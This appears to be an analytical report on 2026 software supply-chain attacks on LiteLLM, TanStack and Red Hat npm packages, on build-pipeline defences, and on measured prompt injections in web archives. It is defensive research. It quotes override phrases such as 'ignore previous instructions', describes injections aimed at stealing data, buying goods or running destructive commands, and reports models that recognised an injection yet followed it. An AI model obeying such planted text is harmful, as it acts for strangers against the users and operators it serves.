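LiteLLM is open-source Python software that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language models. A company can include it in a program as a package or run it as a gateway, a server between its applications and the model providers. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that many teams run their own gateway to put OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and local models behind one interface that has budgets and logs.

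If the retailer ran such a gateway, the support agent would send every request there, and the gateway would forward each one with the right provider's key. The engineers could then switch models without changing the agent. But one database would hold the retailer's keys for every provider, and anyone who stole them could run models at the retailer's expense, which is known as LLMjacking. An attacker who took over the gateway could also read the requests, including customers' emails and payment records.

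Attackers can get into some gateways without any malware. *Off Guard* (Cohen and Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, done for the cloud-security company Wiz. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. A malicious release is a wider threat because it can also infect secured gateways.

### A security scanner in the build pipeline

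LiteLLM's build servers ran Trivy, the vulnerability scanner that hackerbot-claw had attacked a few weeks earlier. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how a compromised version of Trivy led to malicious releases of LiteLLM:

1. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy, which means fixing it to one known version. A security scan therefore fetched and ran the compromised version.
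2. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment. LiteLLM kept its release credentials there in environment variables, which any program running in that environment can read, and the compromised scanner gave the attackers access to them.
3. On 24 March, the attackers used the PyPI credential to upload version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM at 10:39 UTC, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards.

The attackers uploaded the files directly to PyPI, so the malware never appeared in LiteLLM's public source code on GitHub. An engineer who read that code before installing the package would not have found the malware.

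Dholakia and Jaff call the Trivy explanation their present understanding. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also mentions that somebody may have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. The Trivy explanation is probably right, but a direct upload would look much the same if the attackers had stolen valid credentials from a maintainer. Neither account explains how the attackers got into Trivy.

The malware searched for passwords, SSH keys (which give access to other computers), cloud credentials and database logins, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the gateway's server code. Version 1.82.8 also included a .pth file, which Python reads whenever it starts, so any Python program on the computer could set off the malware.

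The .pth file also led to the malware's discovery. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the file accidentally caused a "fork bomb", in which processes keep starting more processes, and crashed a system at the firm FutureSearch. Researchers there found the malware at 11:48 UTC. The attackers then flooded the public discussion on GitHub with bots and closed it using a compromised maintainer account.

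Gateways that ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image used pinned dependencies. LiteLLM had not pinned the scanner in its pipeline. The malware mainly threatened developers' computers and build servers that fetched the newest package from PyPI. Some of their owners may not have known that they used LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as a dependency. If the retailer's build server had rebuilt the support agent at noon that day, the malware could have taken the retailer's release credential too.

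### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM reports that the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The malware was first reported about halfway through that period. An upload at 10:39 UTC would put the quarantine at 13:11 UTC, while Integrity360 puts it at 13:38.

PyPI's figure is more credible than LiteLLM's because PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. FutureSearch also found the malware 69 minutes after the first upload, and was still adding warnings to *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) at 13:03. The download count also supports PyPI's figure. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, which over 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, while LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute across all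 versions.

The difference could matter to a company checking whether the attack affected it. LiteLLM's page included a user-contributed script that searches a company's GitHub build logs for the malicious versions. By default, the script checks only runs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. If the packages stayed up until 13:11, it would miss builds that started in the last 27 minutes. About 21,000 downloads would have occurred in that time if downloads were spread evenly. LiteLLM's written advice, however, applied to anyone who had installed the package before 16:00.

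### How many installations were unpinned

PyPI also used the download count to estimate the share of installs that were unpinned, meaning they fetched the newest version automatically. At 1,700 installs a minute, one would expect 258,400 installs in 152 minutes. The malicious versions accounted for 119,000, or about 46% of that total. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs were unpinned.

That range is reasonable, but it depends on a rough average. PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at 15 to 20 million installs a week, which gives a share of 53% at the low end and 39% at the high end. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, published by Mozilla.ai, reports more than 95 million downloads a month, which would reduce the share to 36% or less. The attack took place around midday in Europe on a Tuesday, when the install rate may have differed from the weekly average.

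As with Cline's download count, repeated automated installs can inflate these numbers. A few careless projects with frequent installs could account for much of the 46%, and the malware may have reached far fewer than 119,000 computers.

### The August estimates

In August, news reports gave much larger damage figures. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reported that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of CI/CD pipelines, though the headline omits "may have". Four days later, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data ... leaked online* (2026) also gave a figure of more than 2,500 organisations, but its headline refers to a leak of terabytes of data, which is a different claim from the exposure of credentials.

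"Hundreds of thousands" of pipelines means at least 200,000, which is hard to reconcile with PyPI's count of about 119,000 downloads. PyPI's count leaves out installs from companies' own copies of the package, but these would have to be very common to explain the gap. The figure would make more sense as a count of stolen files or records, since several could come from one pipeline.

The figure of 2,500 organisations is more plausible, though it could include some that never installed LiteLLM, because anyone who ran the compromised Trivy could have lost credentials the same way LiteLLM did. TechRadar's summary conflates the two thefts by attributing the loss of LiteLLM users' cloud keys to Trivy. Attackers also may not have used every exposed credential. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of how many organisations had reason to check whether they were affected.

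### The TanStack worm

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm within about six minutes. According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026), the attacker did not steal an npm token. TanStack used trusted publishing, in which GitHub gives a running workflow a short-lived identity token and npm accepts releases from any workflow the project has approved. LiteLLM adopted PyPI's similar system after the March attack.

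The attacker stole the identity token while the workflow was running:

1. They opened a pull request from their own copy of TanStack's code. A workflow that measures package size automatically built the proposed code, which ran the attacker's program on TanStack's build server.
2. The program put tampered files into a cache that the release workflow also used, much as Khan had described for Cline.
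3. The attacker changed the pull request so that it contained no changes and closed it. The tampered files stayed in the cache.
4. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the tampered files, and the attacker's code read the identity token from the server's memory and published to npm.

The size-measuring workflow's author knew that running strangers' code was dangerous and had tried to limit that job to read-only access. But GitHub's permission settings don't control what a job saves to the cache. The release workflow's tests then failed, so it skipped its publishing step, but the malware published the packages itself.

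The malicious packages also had valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of the source code and build process that produced a file. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that these attestations pointed to the correct repository and workflow. They were accurate on both points because the attacker's code was running inside TanStack's release workflow when it published the packages. A user who checked only that a package came from that workflow would have accepted it.

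When someone installed an affected package, the malware collected their credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm. It also looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malicious code, which made it a worm. After the March attack, PyPI had described the same cycle, in which malware steals a developer's tokens and attackers use them to compromise more packages.

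According to LiteLLM's summary of findings by the security firm Aikido, the wider campaign, called Mini Shai-Hulud, affected more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages was the model developer Mistral AI's. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't use that package.

### Two computers at OpenAI

The malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026), OpenAI reported unauthorised access to some internal code repositories that the two employees could open, and the theft of "limited credential material" from those repositories. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data, changed its software or misused the stolen credentials.

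Those repositories also held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps. A computer or phone checks the signature to confirm that an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief with a certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced its certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. It waited until then to revoke the old Mac certificate because revoking it sooner might have caused Apple's software to block new installations of genuine apps. In the meantime, OpenAI arranged for new apps signed with that certificate to be refused the extra approval that macOS normally requires.

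OpenAI had begun configuring employees' computers to reject very new packages, but the two affected computers did not yet have that setting.

The consequences lasted longer at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. It was hit on the same day and later described the attack as a ransom incident. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, began investigating there on 1 June. According to Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code delivered to users.

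### LiteLLM's second compromise

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a new pipeline with isolated environments. In October, an attacker took over that pipeline with stolen GitHub login tokens. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake made in May.

| Date (UTC times) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to a platform it used for running AI agents. It removed the key from public view and marked it for revocation, but never revoked it. |
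| 10 October | The attacker used the key to enter the platform and copied a GitHub login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. |
| 10–21 October | The attacker ran workflows in internal repositories to collect more secrets, including the login tokens of two engineers. |
| 21 October, about 11:40 | The attacker published version 1.107.0 on PyPI and as Docker images. |
| 13:23 | LiteLLM had the PyPI release frozen. |
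| 14:20 | LiteLLM finished removing the Docker images. |

The agent platform was an experiment in which AI agents proposed changes to code on GitHub. The agents needed permission to open pull requests, but the platform's token gave full control of every LiteLLM repository. GitHub treats such a token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it doesn't ask for a second check before sensitive actions. The attack didn't require prompt injection, but least privilege would have helped here as it does against injection, because a token limited to opening pull requests in one repository would have given the attacker far less access.

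The attacker first tried to get a change through normal review that would make the release system fetch its package from a malicious repository. When that failed, they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change. Normally, a LiteLLM release also needs approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it.

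Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax the approval rule. The stricter rule might therefore only have made the attack easier to notice.

The October malware had better access to gateways than the March malware. Several of LiteLLM's standard Docker labels, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to infected images, so a company could get the malware by updating its gateway in the usual way. Cornelißen, citing an analysis by the security firm SafeDep, reports that the malware took the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. It also took browser passwords, cloud credentials and tokens for AI development tools. As in March, it used a .pth file to run whenever Python started.

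*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could be used to run. Unlike the download count alone, this testing is good evidence that the attacker used some of the stolen credentials.

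If LiteLLM's normal rate was still 1,700 installs a minute, 49,000 downloads in the 103 minutes before the freeze would be about 28% of all installs, compared with 46% in March. More users may have started pinning versions or delaying updates. But the comparison is only weak evidence of this, because the normal rate may have changed and Wiz may not count downloads the same way as PyPI.

### TeamPCP and the arrests

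The March attack on LiteLLM was later linked to a hacking group called TeamPCP. Martin reports that by 26 October, Australian police had charged two men they allege are members. He describes the October attacker as unidentified.

Both attacks on LiteLLM used a .pth file and sent stolen data to an address resembling LiteLLM's own. This is only weak evidence that the same people were responsible for both, because researchers had published detailed descriptions of the March malware and anyone could have copied it. To read the server's memory, the TanStack attacker copied a published script word for word, including the comment crediting its author.

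### What incident reports leave out

A project can examine its own logs but not its users' computers. Jensen and Wang could therefore reconstruct how the attacker reached LiteLLM's release system, but they could not say which companies ran the malware or what each one lost. TanStack's post-mortem, written on the day of the attack, listed the number of affected downloads as an open question. Companies that install malware know more about their own losses but have little reason to publish them. Five days after LiteLLM's October release, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through it.

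Companies that report an incident may still leave out important details. OpenAI disclosed that its signing keys were "impacted", but not whether the attacker copied them, how long the malware ran, or how the company discovered it. Replacing the certificates was sensible, but without these details it is hard to judge whether it was necessary or only a precaution.

Early reports can also be wrong. On 21 October, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to compromise several independent security controls. Two days later, Jensen and Wang showed that the controls were not fully independent, because the attacker could use the owner's token to switch some of them off. The two acknowledge that some of the earlier updates were inaccurate or incomplete.

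People can report only the attacks that somebody noticed. A programming error exposed the March malware. Linsley thinks TanStack was lucky that the attacker's code broke the tests, because a more careful attacker could have kept publishing for hours.

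## Controls on the build pipeline, checked against the incidents

Pinning packages and delaying updates protect the retailer when it installs software, while isolated jobs and short-lived credentials protect it when it publishes software.

### Pinning dependencies by hash

A build server that installs a package by name alone gets whatever version is newest at that moment. A lock file prevents this by listing an exact version of every dependency, along with a hash, a short code computed from the package's contents. The installer recomputes the hash after each download and rejects the package if the hashes don't match. This check can't detect a package that was already unsafe when the engineers locked it.

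Pinning a version number without a hash gives less protection. PyPI used to let maintainers add files to a release of any age, for instance to support a new version of Python, so an attacker with a maintainer's stolen credential could have added malware to a version that people had trusted for years. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than two weeks old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026).

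Pinning also protects against malicious versions of a dependency published after a review, which the review cannot catch. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration with an agent skill, a package of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do. One script named a dependency without specifying a version. At the time of review, that dependency was harmless or did not exist. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the script would fetch it the next time it ran.

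The tools inside the pipeline need pinning too, as LiteLLM's unpinned Trivy scanner showed. For tools stored on GitHub, PyPI recommends pinning to a commit hash because anyone with write access to the tool's repository can point a version tag at different code.

### Waiting before an update

Engineers have to update their pinned dependencies eventually, and an update may bring in malware. A dependency cooldown makes the installer ignore any release younger than a chosen age, in the hope that somebody will discover malware before the installer accepts the release. Willison (2026) lists five package managers for Python and JavaScript that added such a setting between October 2025 and February 2026.

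In the March attack on LiteLLM, the attackers uploaded the first malicious version at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:11, 2 hours and 32 minutes later. If the retailer's server had rebuilt the support agent at noon that day with a three-day wait on new releases, it would have considered only releases uploaded before noon on 21 March and installed an older version. The malicious version would not have become eligible until 10:39 on 27 March, more than 69 hours after the quarantine. Even a three-hour wait would have been enough. Telnyx, another package that attackers compromised after the Trivy breach, would have needed a four-hour wait, because PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine it.

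According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 92% of them within 24 hours; about 160 took longer. Most malware on PyPI is in new packages, though, rather than in popular ones that an attacker has taken over. William Woodruff, who made the case for waiting periods in November 2025, examined ten prominent attacks on open-source projects. In eight of them, the attacker had less than a week before detection, according to *package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026). Woodruff estimates that a waiting period would cut exposure by 80–90%. That is plausible for attacks like those ten, but his sample could include only attacks that had been detected.

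Waiting can also delay security fixes. *YUL* (2026) points out that an outdated dependency exposes a project to flaws that attackers already exploit. PyPI agrees and advises combining the wait with a vulnerability scanner, so that engineers can install urgent fixes at once. Dependabot and Renovate, two programs that propose updates, skip the wait for security updates by default.

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson objects that somebody has to install a new release first, and calls the people who don't wait "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". Woodruff replied that security companies do the detecting and have a financial incentive to do it quickly (Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*). PyPI likewise expects the delay to give researchers and its own administrators time to act. The March attacks support both sides. Trusted reporters set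 off an automatic quarantine of Telnyx, but FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because it had crashed one of the firm's own systems. If everyone had waited, that crash would have happened later, and scanners would have had to find the malware without it.

Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds each release for a few days before publishing it. This would protect people who never change a setting, and could alert maintainers to a release they hadn't made. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better, but thinks it would be hard to take instant publication away from programmers who are used to it.

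PyPI recommends setting the wait for the whole computer rather than for each project. A computer-wide setting also covers packages that a coding agent installs, provided the agent uses the same package manager and doesn't override the setting. The security company Bloom Security estimates that agents install nearly 350 packages a month on a developer's machine (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*).

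### Isolating build jobs

A compromised tool can steal only what its job can access. Dholakia and Jaff explain that after the March attack, LiteLLM planned separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. With that separation, the malicious scanner would have had no PyPI credential to steal.

The separation has to include caches, which attackers used at TanStack, and probably at Cline, to reach a job that could publish. GitHub has since made the cache read-only for workflows with untrusted triggers, according to *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026). People who install a package can't verify that its jobs were isolated, because they can't see how the project arranged them.

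### Trusted Publishing

A stolen token for a package registry may work for months. Trusted Publishing, the system TanStack used, replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived identity tokens from GitHub. If an identity token matches the repository and workflow file that the maintainer registered, the registry returns a credential that expires within minutes. A successful upload must therefore have come from a run of that workflow in that repository.

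The details npm checks before accepting a release can be easy for an attacker to match. On 1 June 2026, an attacker published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with malware that stole credentials. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) traces the releases to a maintainer's GitHub account, which was probably stolen. Red Hat's main branch accepted only reviewed changes, so the attacker created temporary branches, some of which existed for only a second. Each contained a new workflow with the same filename as the real one. npm checked the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch, so it accepted the releases.

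A project can prevent this by requiring a GitHub environment, a setting that limits publishing to approved branches. Publishing from arbitrary branches worked, so BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat had not required one. npm also offers staged publishing, which is likewise optional and holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication step. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) observes that GitHub turned on only the moderate protections automatically and that maintainers must still choose the strongest ones.

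### The SlugFest flaw

Bloom Security found that npm's Trusted Publishing could also accept a release from the wrong repository. GitHub gives every repository a number that stays the same if the owner renames or transfers it, and includes that number in the identity token. Until a project's first release through Trusted Publishing, npm checked only the repository's name. If a maintainer registered a repository with npm, then renamed or deleted it before publishing from it, a stranger could claim the old name, add a workflow with the right filename, and publish the maintainer's package. Strangers could take over abandoned names on Hugging Face in much the same way.

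Bloom called the flaw SlugFest and counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with a combined total of over a million downloads a month. They averaged several hundred each, so most were fairly obscure. The researchers carried out the whole attack on a package of their own. Zorz adds that the resulting release had a valid provenance attestation naming the attacker's repository. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

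Bloom reported it on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that a new registration now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes through it. The first successful release ties the registration to the repository's permanent identity. An attacker can therefore use an abandoned name for at most two days if the project never published from it. GitHub's statement did not make clear whether it had also tied older registrations to permanent identities.

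### Provenance attestations and SLSA levels

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the repository, commit, workflow and build service used to build a file. An installer can compare these with the expected values and reject a file that has no attestation. LiteLLM's malicious March versions bypassed the project's pipeline. They would have failed this check if the project's releases had normally carried attestations and installers had required them.

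A valid attestation shows where a file was built, but it does not prove that nobody tampered with the build. The build levels in SLSA, a specification for supply-chain security, help in judging that risk. Level 1 requires a record of the build. Level 2 also requires a hosted build service to sign the record. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build cannot alter another's cache or environment and the code being built cannot reach the signing key.

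Several reports said the malicious TanStack packages had SLSA level 3 attestations. The SLSA project disputes this, because npm's built-in attestations meet only level 2 and TanStack's builds shared a cache. It argues that a platform that met level 3 would have prevented the attack. The project is defending its own specification, but its argument is sound for the route this attacker took.

Level 3 would not have prevented the attack of 28 August 2026 on @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, an npm package that generates code. Its release workflow ran whenever somebody commented "npm publish" on a pull request, and it didn't check who had written the comment. *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* (Sharma, 2026) reports that an outsider opened two pull requests and posted the comment. The workflow fetched the outsider's code and ran it in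 a job that had permission to publish. The attacker released ten malicious versions without needing to steal an npm token.

Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that the malicious packages had valid provenance. That record was accurate, because the project's real workflow had published them. Isolating builds from each other could not have helped, since the project had configured this build to run outsiders' code. npm now refuses identity tokens from workflows triggered by a comment.

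Installers can catch more malicious packages by checking more of what attestations contain. The record for at least one malicious Red Hat package listed the temporary branch, so a rule accepting only release branches would have rejected the package. TanStack's records listed the correct branch, but both workflow runs that published the packages had ended in failure, so SLSA suggests also checking whether the run succeeded. It also recommends rebuilders, independent parties who build the same source on their own machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always gives an identical file, a difference between the two results reveals tampering.

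Some programmers would rather have authors sign their own packages, as Linux distributions do. InfoQ quotes one reply, that compromised build infrastructure will sign malicious packages too. Authors could avoid this by keeping their keys off the build server, but they would then have to inspect each finished file before signing it.

### Seven attacks and five controls

Each cell in the table shows whether a control would probably have stopped the attack, limited it or not helped. Pinning, waiting and attestation checks apply to people installing the package, and the other two controls apply to the project publishing it. All entries assume the control was in place before the attack.

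| Attack | Hash pinning | Three-day wait | Isolated jobs | Short-lived credentials | Attestation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Stopped: installers keep the older version | Stopped: on npm for four hours | Stopped, if the job that checked titles also had a read-only token | Limited: no lasting npm token to steal, but the attacker could start the publishing workflow | Probably stopped, if Nx normally published attestations: an upload from elsewhere has none |
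| Cline, February 2026 | Stopped, but only for people who installed the tool from a lock file | Stopped: Cline replaced the version after about eight hours | Probably stopped: the likely route used a shared cache | Limited: the attacker could not have kept a working token for later | Probably stopped, on the same condition as for Nx |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stopped: the image with pinned packages was safe | Stopped: PyPI acted after 2 hours 32 minutes | Stopped, if the scanner was the route | Limited: no lasting PyPI token for the scanner to copy | Stopped, if LiteLLM had normally published attestations |
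| TanStack, May 2026 | Stopped: installers keep older versions | Probably stopped: OpenAI's two infected computers lacked this setting | Stopped: outsiders' code could not have changed the release job's cache | No help: the attacker used the token immediately | No help: repository, workflow and branch were all correct |
| Red Hat, June 2026 | Stopped for installers | Stopped for installers: npm removed the versions within about 11 hours | No help: the attacker wrote a new release job | No help: npm accepted any branch | Stopped only if installers checked the branch |
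| @7nohe package, August 2026 | Stopped: installers keep the older version | Stopped: available for about three hours | Stopped: outsiders' code would have run in a job that could not publish | No help: outsiders' code ran in a job that could get a credential | No help: the project's real workflow published the files |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Stopped, if companies also pinned Docker images by hash | Stopped on PyPI, which froze the release after 103 minutes; Docker images need their own wait | No help: the attacker could change the release system itself | No help: the attacker used stolen logins to start and approve a release | Probably no help: LiteLLM's own pipeline made the release |

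The three-hour figure for the @7nohe package comes from Wiz (2026). It is consistent with OSV's *MAL-2026-15494* (2026), a public malware record that appeared just under three hours after the first malicious stable version.

Waiting does well in this table partly because somebody noticed each attack within a day. A backdoor that stayed hidden for months would get past a three-day wait, and engineers could pin the infected version without knowing it. Pinning and waiting still have an advantage for the retailer, because they work the same way however the attacker got into someone else's pipeline.

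Neither would have protected Red Hat's own developers from a second part of the June attack. The attacker also added files to existing branches, and these files ran malware when a developer opened the branch in a code editor or in Claude Code. Removing the packages from npm did not remove these files.

### Rules for AI agents on build servers

These incidents support denying secrets and write access to any agent that reads issues, comments or outsiders' code. Work that needs either should run in a separate job that does not process outsiders' text.

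An agent needs to reach its model, but the model provider's key is itself a secret. The attack on Google's Gemini agent exposed such a key. A separate service could hold the key and forward the agent's requests, so the agent could use the model without being able to reveal the key. Products are also starting to need fewer stored credentials. GitHub now lets its Copilot command-line agent run on build servers with the workflow's built-in token, so a project doesn't have to create a personal access token. The built-in token still needs narrow permissions.

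Write access includes access to caches and branches as well as releases. A triage agent doesn't need any of it if it returns a label as plain text. A second job, which runs ordinary code, checks that the label is on a short list of permitted labels before applying it. This job must treat the agent's answer as untrusted input, because an injected instruction may have determined it.

In the Red Hat malware attack, the attacker's settings file configured Claude Code to run a program at the start of each session, before the model had read anything. Even a model that ignores injected instructions would not prevent this, so an agent should open an unreviewed branch only in a job where running hostile code would do little harm.

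### Signed model files

Signing a model works much like signing a package. Under the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, the developer computes a hash of each file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can then confirm that the files are the ones the developer signed, though not that they are free of backdoors.

NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking the signature at download was still a manual step. Software can do this check automatically before a model starts, and Red Hat distributes a version of it.

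According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers on open model hubs commonly sign a model's weights but not its templates and configuration files, which people change after release. A template determines how a program arranges text for the model, so an attacker could alter the model's behaviour without touching a signed file. Signing the whole folder and checking the signature before use would prevent that attack, but the paper reports that this practice is rare on open hubs.

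Users also change the weights themselves. Many run a quantised model, whose weights have been rounded to save memory. Rounding produces a different file, so the original signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a verifiability gap. The retailer could close it for its own agent by downloading the signed original, rounding the weights itself and signing the result.

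### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a list of what went into a piece of software. For the support agent, it would include the mail parser and every package the parser depends on, the exact version of the downloaded model, and the ticket archive used for fine-tuning. It shows only what its maker recorded and, unlike a hash check, doesn't block anything.

A complete list of the packages in each program is mainly useful after an attack. With one, the retailer could have found version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM in minutes, even if another package had installed it, and known which passwords to change. But the list for a finished program usually leaves out tools that ran only on the build server, so a search for Trivy could have found nothing unless the retailer also kept a list for the pipeline.

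CycloneDX, a standard format for listing a system's components, covers models and datasets as well as packages, and is an international standard, ECMA-424. Its use is harder to establish. A model developer can name a dataset without listing the web pages in it, so a retailer that receives the list still can't tell whether one of those pages was poisoned.

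## Counts of injected text, malicious packages and unsafe add-ons

Estimating how common attacks are requires searching material that, unlike disclosures and incident reports, wasn't selected for containing them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They checked 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions".

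The search produced 27,860 matches. The team removed tutorials, news articles and other text that only discussed prompt injection, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. That is about eight pages in every million, or one website in 87,000. The total usually quoted from the study, about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, includes 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for computers connected to the internet. The team queried these search engines specifically for injections, so those results can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

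Most of the texts were copies or near-copies of each other, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The most common was a request for the model to return random numbers. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in content that others had supplied, such as job advertisements, and under 2% were in comments and similar posts. The table shows the apparent purposes of the full set of 15,387 texts, some of which had more than one.

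| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the model produce garbage | 8,469 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Make AI visitors reveal themselves | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Run a destructive command | 157 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues class the requests for garbage as offensive, but they also conclude that the main targets were crawlers and scrapers, which copy web pages in bulk. A site owner who wants to spoil a scraper's copy has good reason to ask for garbage, so much of what the study counted looks like a dispute over scraping. Fewer than one text in a thousand was written to steal anything.

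These figures are a lower bound because a keyword search finds only the wordings its designers anticipated. It misses most injections in other languages, in images or in encoded text. A site can also show an injection only to AI visitors and give ordinary crawlers a clean page. The search probably misses the more careful attacks too. The email that got past Microsoft's classifier read like a business request, and the issue title in Khan's attack on Cline was worded as a request for a routine installation, so the search might have missed both. Common Crawl also contains no private mail or support tickets, the main ways a stranger can reach the retailer's agent.

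### How models responded to texts from real pages

The same team took 100 of the injections, all worded differently, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarising.

| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Run failed |
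|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text did worst, at 8%. The team's explanation is that converting a page to plain text removes the clues that a sentence was hidden, so an injection looks like part of the article. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, and the HTML often shows this, for example when a sentence is in a comment or in text one pixel high.

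Many runs on HTML and full responses produced no usable answer because the page was too long for the model's context window, which partly explains the low rates in those rows. However, these runs account for little of the difference, since leaving them out raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and about 0.3% for full responses.

Closed commercial models followed the injection in 5 of 800 trials. They flagged it in about a quarter of their runs, compared with 5% for small models. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction but still followed it, for instance by switching to German.

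These rates are far below those of adaptive attacks in laboratory experiments, as one would expect from fixed texts that were mostly copied and not adjusted to any particular model. The trials measured how often an injection changed a summary and involved no tools. An agent with a payment tool and a longer task could do better or worse.

### Google's scan

Google published its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Google also started by searching for typical phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place in its document, and had people check the results. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 25,000 to 33,000.

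Most of the texts were pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests to keep AI systems away, or harmless guidance on how to summarise the page. One site tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. A few texts were written to steal data or delete files, and Google thought most of those were experiments or pranks by individual site authors. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

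Google and Khodayari's team therefore agree that the injections on public web pages are mostly crude. But they searched editions of the same archive using similar methods, so they would tend to miss the same things.

### Security vendors' cases

Several security companies have published lists of injections they found on live sites. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes 13 cases. The most elaborate was a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount, which contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an advertising reviewer in actual use. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at the security company Forcepoint, lists ten more injections.

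These lists overlap, so adding them together would count some sites twice. A site with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal is on both. A supposed running blog with instructions for agents to buy shoes is on Unit 42's list and on one that Zscaler published in July.

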